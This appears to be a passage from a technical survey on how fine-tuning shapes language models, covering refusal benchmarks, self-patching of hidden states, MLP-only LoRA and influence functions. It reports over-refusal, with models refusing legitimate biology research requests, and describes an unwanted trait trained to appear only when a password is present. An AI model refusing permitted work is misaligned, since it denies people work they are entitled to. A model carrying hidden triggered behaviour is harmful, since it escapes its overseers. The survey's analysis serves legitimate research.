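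*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still used 214 of the test's safe prompts to check whether its models refused too much. More recent tests show that the problem persists in specialized subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models biological research requests at three levels of risk. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.6% for several models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6, and three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model that refused only according to risk would not do this, though a high overall rate could also reflect a developer's decision to be cautious about biology.

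### Separating a condition from a cue

A refusal to explain how to kill a Python process doesn't prove that the word "kill" was responsible, because the model might refuse to explain how to stop one as well. To find out, a tester has to vary the danger and the word independently:

| Request | A model that relies on "kill" | A model that checks for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | Refuses | Answers |
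| Stop a Python process | Answers | Answers |
| Kill a person | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same harm, in neutral words | Answers | Refuses |

XSTest's pairs compare the first and third rows. The second row shows whether the word makes a difference when there is no danger, and the fourth shows whether the model detects danger without the word. Ordinary training data mostly resemble the second and third rows, which both models get right.

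The same approach can test what condition a model has learned for a trained behaviour. One test rewords the instruction without its key words, to see whether the model responds to the meaning. Another keeps the key words but reverses the meaning, to see whether the words alone trigger the behaviour. The models that took on the Hitler persona after an instruction *not* to adopt an unexpected character failed the second test, so they had not learned the condition stated in their training instruction. The untrained model should be tested on the same prompts, since some of them may change its behaviour too.

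When a condition has two parts, each part needs to be tested separately. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show an unwanted trait only when the prompt contained both the inoculation instruction and a password. The training data included clean examples with the instruction alone and with wrong passwords. At test time, they tried the instruction without a password, the password without the instruction, nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one. All of these produced substantially less of the trait than the full combination in every setup where the paper reports the strongest alternative password. SFT can therefore teach a fairly precise condition when the data include near-misses, although a password is much easier to recognize than a dangerous request.

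## Looking inside the model

Two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. Looking at their internal activity or weights could reveal the difference even if no tester has thought of the near-miss on which their answers differ.

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with examples in the prompt as ways to teach Llama 3 8B a labeling task. The model had to label pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line each pair fell. With 200 examples per label, both methods reached similar accuracy over all 10,000 possible pairs. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activity at the end of the prompt had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label. The prompted model kept much more information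 about the individual pairs at every layer.

The prompted and fine-tuned models also made different mistakes. The prompted model's boundary tended to shift towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger, and the fine-tuned model's boundary did so less. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model ignored the numbers and continued the pattern. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuning generalizes less well from a few examples, but seeing the two together doesn't show that one causes the other.

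### Training only the feed-forward layers

These models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Earlier research had linked MLP layers to stored facts. To find out whether theorems are stored there too, Peng and colleagues repeated their theorem training with LoRA on the MLP layers alone.

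Training only the MLP layers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B its best GeoQA score, 69.7%, compared with 66.9% for training all layers. MLP-only training also did better for the two other image models. On the text benchmarks, it scored higher in nine of the 18 comparisons and lower in the other nine, with an average difference of about 0.2 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers are the model's main "rule library".

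The experiment shows that changing the MLP layers is enough to produce the gain, but not that the rules are stored there. The frozen attention layers still act on the output of the MLP layers below them, so a small change in an MLP layer can alter which tokens a later attention layer combines. The model may have encoded a theorem before fine-tuning, in weights spread over both kinds of layer, and the new MLP weights may only make it use the theorem more often.

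Peng and colleagues did not train the attention layers alone. If that had worked equally well, the attention layers would be the rule library by the same reasoning. A fair comparison would also give both versions the same number of trainable weights, because MLP layers are usually the larger part of a block. The researchers also did not try ordinary SFT on the MLP layers alone. If that also matched ordinary SFT on all layers, the finding would be about LoRA in general, not theorems. With less compute, they could take the model trained on all layers, remove the adapter from one kind of layer at a time, and see which removal destroys the gain.

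### Weight changes and hidden-state drift

Peng and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the model. The weight change compares the weights $W$ before and after training, and the drift compares the hidden states $h$, the lists of numbers that represent a token inside the model:

$$\text{weight change} = \frac{\|W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\|}{\|W_{\text{before}}\|} \qquad \text{drift} = \frac{\|h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}\|}{\|h_{\text{before}}\|}$$

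They measured the drift in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over a set of prompts and the model's 28 blocks. Theorem training changed the weights more than ordinary SFT did (0.602% against 0.506%) but moved the hidden states much less (27.8% against 87.1%). It moved them less in every block, and the gap widened from 5.6% against 5.9% in the first block to 47% against 142% in the 26th.

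A smaller weight change can produce a larger drift because drift depends on the change's direction as well as its size. For example, a layer that passes each of its 1,000 inputs on unchanged has a weight matrix with a norm of about 31.6, so a 0.5% change has a norm of about 0.16. If LoRA puts the whole change into one direction, an input pointing that way moves by 16%, while an input at right angles to it doesn't move.

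The choice of prompts could explain the low drift more simply than the idea that theorem training preserved what the model knew. If the measurement used mathematics problems, only ordinary SFT had trained directly on prompts of that kind. The hidden state at the last prompt token also determines the first token of the answer, so part of the drift may reflect only a new way of opening a solution. Peng and colleagues measured a single checkpoint and acknowledge that the figures don't establish why one model generalizes better.

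### Facts that a model stores but can't use

Researchers can learn more from hidden states by changing them and seeing how the answer changes. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) does this for fine-tuned facts. The researchers took pairs of linked facts from a biomedical database, for example that the gene SLC12A6 is active in the female reproductive system and that potassium chloride targets this gene. They fine-tuned models on each fact separately. Then they asked "chaining" questions, such as which drug targets the gene active in the female reproductive system, and "intersection" questions, which ask for the item that several facts have in common.

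All six Qwen and Llama models recalled at least 98.6% of the single facts. On chaining questions they scored between 7.8% and 18.2%. The paper calls this the Knowing-Using Gap and measures it in two ways:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{recall}} - A_{\text{use}} \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{use}} - T_{\text{recall}}$$

$A$ is accuracy and $T$ is the epoch at which the model first succeeds reliably. The 7B Qwen model recalled 99.6% of the facts but answered only 12.4% of the chaining questions correctly, an accuracy gap of 87.2 points. A Llama model learned to recall facts after about 7 epochs on average and to chain them after about 12. For intersection questions, the delay was only about one epoch.

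To find out whether the missing knowledge was somewhere in the model, the researchers used a method they call self-patching. They ran the fine-tuned model on a chaining question and saved its hidden state at the first entity in the question (here the female reproductive system) after one layer, the source. They then ran the same question again and overwrote the hidden state at that entity in a target layer with the saved one. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the researchers checked the answer. They repeated this for every pair of source and target layers, or 784 combinations in a model with 28 layers. Because no information enters from outside, a corrected answer means that the model already contained what it needed, but at the wrong layer.

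The table gives accuracy in percent on chaining and intersection questions, in that order. "Best self-patch" counts a question as correct if at least one pair of layers gives the right answer.

| Model | No patch | Written reasoning | Patch from an unrelated fact | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8 / 79.3 | 13.2 / 24.3 | 15.0 / 87.3 | 44.0 / 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4 / 79.8 | 28.8 / 38.7 | 18.4 / 85.6 | 54.2 / 98.6 |
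| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 / 77.4 | 39.0 / 39.8 | 19.4 / 89.0 | 50.4 / 95.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 / 81.5 | – | 20.7 / 91.5 | 40.4 / 96.9 |

Self-patching recovered many of the failed chaining questions, and the result was similar for facts about academic papers and their authors. The last column is an upper limit, because choosing the best of several hundred patches requires knowing the right answer. The column for unrelated facts helps show how much of the gain comes from merely disturbing the model. A patch from an unrelated fact produced between 16% and 29% of the best self-patch's gain on chaining questions and between 31% and 65% on intersection questions, so the evidence for stored but unused knowledge is much weaker for intersection questions. This comparison is fair only if the experiment tried as many unrelated patches as self-patches.

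Written reasoning, which requires no intervention, also closed much of the gap on chaining questions for the largest Qwen model, giving 70% of the gain from self-patching. This makes sense if the model can write down the gene and then look up its drug as a separate fact. It is less clear why reasoning hurt so much on the intersection questions, but fine-tuning on short answers may have made the model worse at writing out its reasoning.

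Nearly all the useful patches moved a state into the middle layers, from either a late layer or an early one. Patches from late layers are easy to explain, because they let the model use information that had arrived too late. The paper takes the patches from early layers as evidence that the knowledge is in the early layers too, and that the middle layers are the bottleneck. But these patches also erase whatever the layers in between had added, so they may help by removing something that interfered.

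The researchers repeated the scan throughout training. Before the model had memorized the two facts, almost no patch helped. Around the time it memorized them, some patches began to work, and the set of working patches then grew. In successful cases, the set eventually included patches with the same source and target layer. Those patches change nothing, so their success only means that the model now answered correctly without patching. In failed cases, the set stopped growing too early. The paper attributes this to the loss being close to zero once the model recalls the facts, which leaves almost nothing to drive further change.

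An earlier version of the paper tried to turn the diagnosis into a practical method using two fixed patches per model, one from about 80% of the way up the stack to the middle and one from about 10%. It reported that these recovered 58% to 75% of the gain from the best self-patch, but the accuracies printed beside that claim give 70% to 77%. They are also strangely uniform, with almost exactly 75% for all three Qwen models on chaining questions and 70% for all three Llama models. Separate measurements on 500 questions would normally vary by several points, so these figures deserve little weight.

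The revised version replaces the fixed patches with additional training that makes the middle layers' representation of a fact more like the late layers'. This nearly doubled chaining accuracy on Qwen and left recall intact. If accuracy started near the values in the table, the model would still get about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't retained the content. A model that answers 5 for the triangle with a 60-degree angle may represent the angle correctly but not use it when choosing a formula. The experiments can't show that this happens, because they involve arbitrary facts rather than conditions on a rule, but researchers could use the same technique to look for it.

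### Whether fine-tuning teaches a rule or selects one

Nobody knows exactly which rules a pretrained model had learned before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They made some of these models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

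One of these abilities was counting how often the letter *a* appears in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count the letter *b*. In some of the training sets, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model can answer correctly on all of these strings by counting *b*, or by counting *a* as before and adding one. The second method is a shortcut that fails on strings where the difference is not one.

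The method the model learned depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1% of the counting tasks in pretraining were about *b*, counting *a* was the easiest ability to reuse, and the fine-tuned model generally did well only on strings that kept the fixed difference. If 30% were about *b*, the model could already count *b*, and it learned to use that ability provided that some of the fine-tuning strings did not keep the difference.

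The researchers looked for the old ability inside the models that had learned the shortcut. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons, chosen because their removal most improved the counting of *a*, restored that ability and made the counting of *b* worse. A simple classifier trained on the models' hidden states could still recover the number of *a*'s. In the Tracr models, where the attention patterns are easy to interpret, attention often still went to *a* after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues call the small change on top of the old ability a "wrapper".

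Each of these tests has a weakness. A classifier can find information that the model no longer uses, and researchers who choose neurons by how much their removal helps are more likely to find some removal that helps. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned the models back to the original task. A model that had taken the shortcut relearned to count *a* perfectly in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model pretrained to count *b*. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*, relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps.

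The same thing happened in small language models that write children's stories. After the models were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, 12% to 69% of their stories still had one, depending on the fine-tuning method. Thirty steps of training in the opposite direction raised this to between 44% and 88%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% in the same number of steps.

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper. These results were clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. When it was a tenth, and there was no fixed difference between the letters to exploit, the attention pattern did change. The models were also tiny, and their abilities were much simpler than doing mathematics.

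If fine-tuning large models works in a similar way, many of the rules that models seem to learn from SFT were already in them, and SFT only selects those rules. The models that learned to identify "City 50337" are a mixed case, because they learned the link to Paris during fine-tuning, but everything they could then say about the city's food came from pretraining. Park and Choi's idea of lifted states is related, since training can reverse what such a state does without changing which inputs activate it.

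The difference matters for applicability conditions. A pretrained model probably knows both the Pythagorean theorem and the general formula for triangles. If SFT on right triangles then leads it to answer 5 when the angle is 60 degrees, it may have lost the general formula, or it may still know the formula but have learned to prefer the theorem. In the second case, a few examples with other angles should quickly get it to use the formula again. Judging whether the recovery is quick requires a comparison with a model that never knew the rule being tested. Such a model is easy to arrange for counting letters but very hard for school mathematics.

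### Which training examples change an answer

Influence methods trace an answer back to the training data instead of to a part of the model. They ask how the loss on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025), which applies the idea to radio receivers, gives the standard formula for the influence of a training example $z_i$ on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$:

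$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss, and the Hessian $H$ is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. A negative result means the example lowers the test loss.

The formula can be checked by hand for a model that consists of one number, $\theta$, and always predicts it. With a loss of $(\theta - z)^2/2$ and training values of 2, 4 and 9, the best $\theta$ is their average, 5, and $H$ is 1. For a test value of 8, the influence of the 9 is $-(5-8)(5-9) = -12$, and the influence of the 2 is $-(5-8)(5-2) = 9$. Giving the 9 more weight moves the prediction towards 8, while giving the 2 more weight moves it away.

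In a language model, the Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it, and the results can become unreliable in deep networks. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured influence directly instead. They fine-tuned a model on a single training sample $t$ and recorded how the loss on another text $p$ changed:

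$$\text{EIF}_t(p) = L_{\text{after } t}(p) - L_{\text{before}}(p)$$

If $t$ and $p$ are the same text, this measure resembles counterfactual memorization on a small scale. If they differ, it shows what else the model learned from $t$.

The researchers tested Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on statements about invented things. One sample stated that a klarbu is a pimjon and that all pimjons have a greev. Training on it barely changed the probability of "a klarbu has a greev", and changed the probability of the opposite statement just as little. After training on separate samples stating that A is bigger than B and that B is bigger than C, the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". Putting both comparisons into one sample helped somewhat. When the statements were in the prompt, the model usually favoured the right conclusion, although word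 order still had too much influence for set membership.

Some of this follows from how a single small update works. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the change in loss is approximately

$$\text{EIF}_t(p) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(t) \cdot \nabla L(p)$$

Swapping $t$ and $p$ doesn't change the right-hand side, so to the extent that the approximation holds, "all squares are rectangles" affects "all rectangles are squares" exactly as much as the second statement affects the first. Matelsky and colleagues found this symmetry in a small network that classified images. Phi-3's influences were asymmetric, but the asymmetry didn't follow the logic of the statements and often depended on the invented words in them.

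The experiment by Matelsky and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that fine-tuned networks are basically lookup machines. Each test changed the model very slightly, with one pass over one sample at a learning rate of one in a million, so it shows how the model starts to change but not the result of full training. The models that identified Paris, for example, needed thousands of training items. Matelsky and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuned models often perform well despite such influences.

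Influence could still help distinguish the kinds of content a model retains. If the answer 10 for a right triangle with sides 6 and 8 depends almost entirely on one nearly identical training example, the model is probably recalling that example. If hundreds of different triangles each contribute a little, it has learned something they share. That could be the Pythagorean theorem or the words "right angle", since every example that supports one also supports the other. It would be more revealing to measure the influence of the same examples on a triangle with sides 3 and 4 and a 60-degree angle between them. If they all make the answer 5 more likely there too, the model is learning the rule without its condition.
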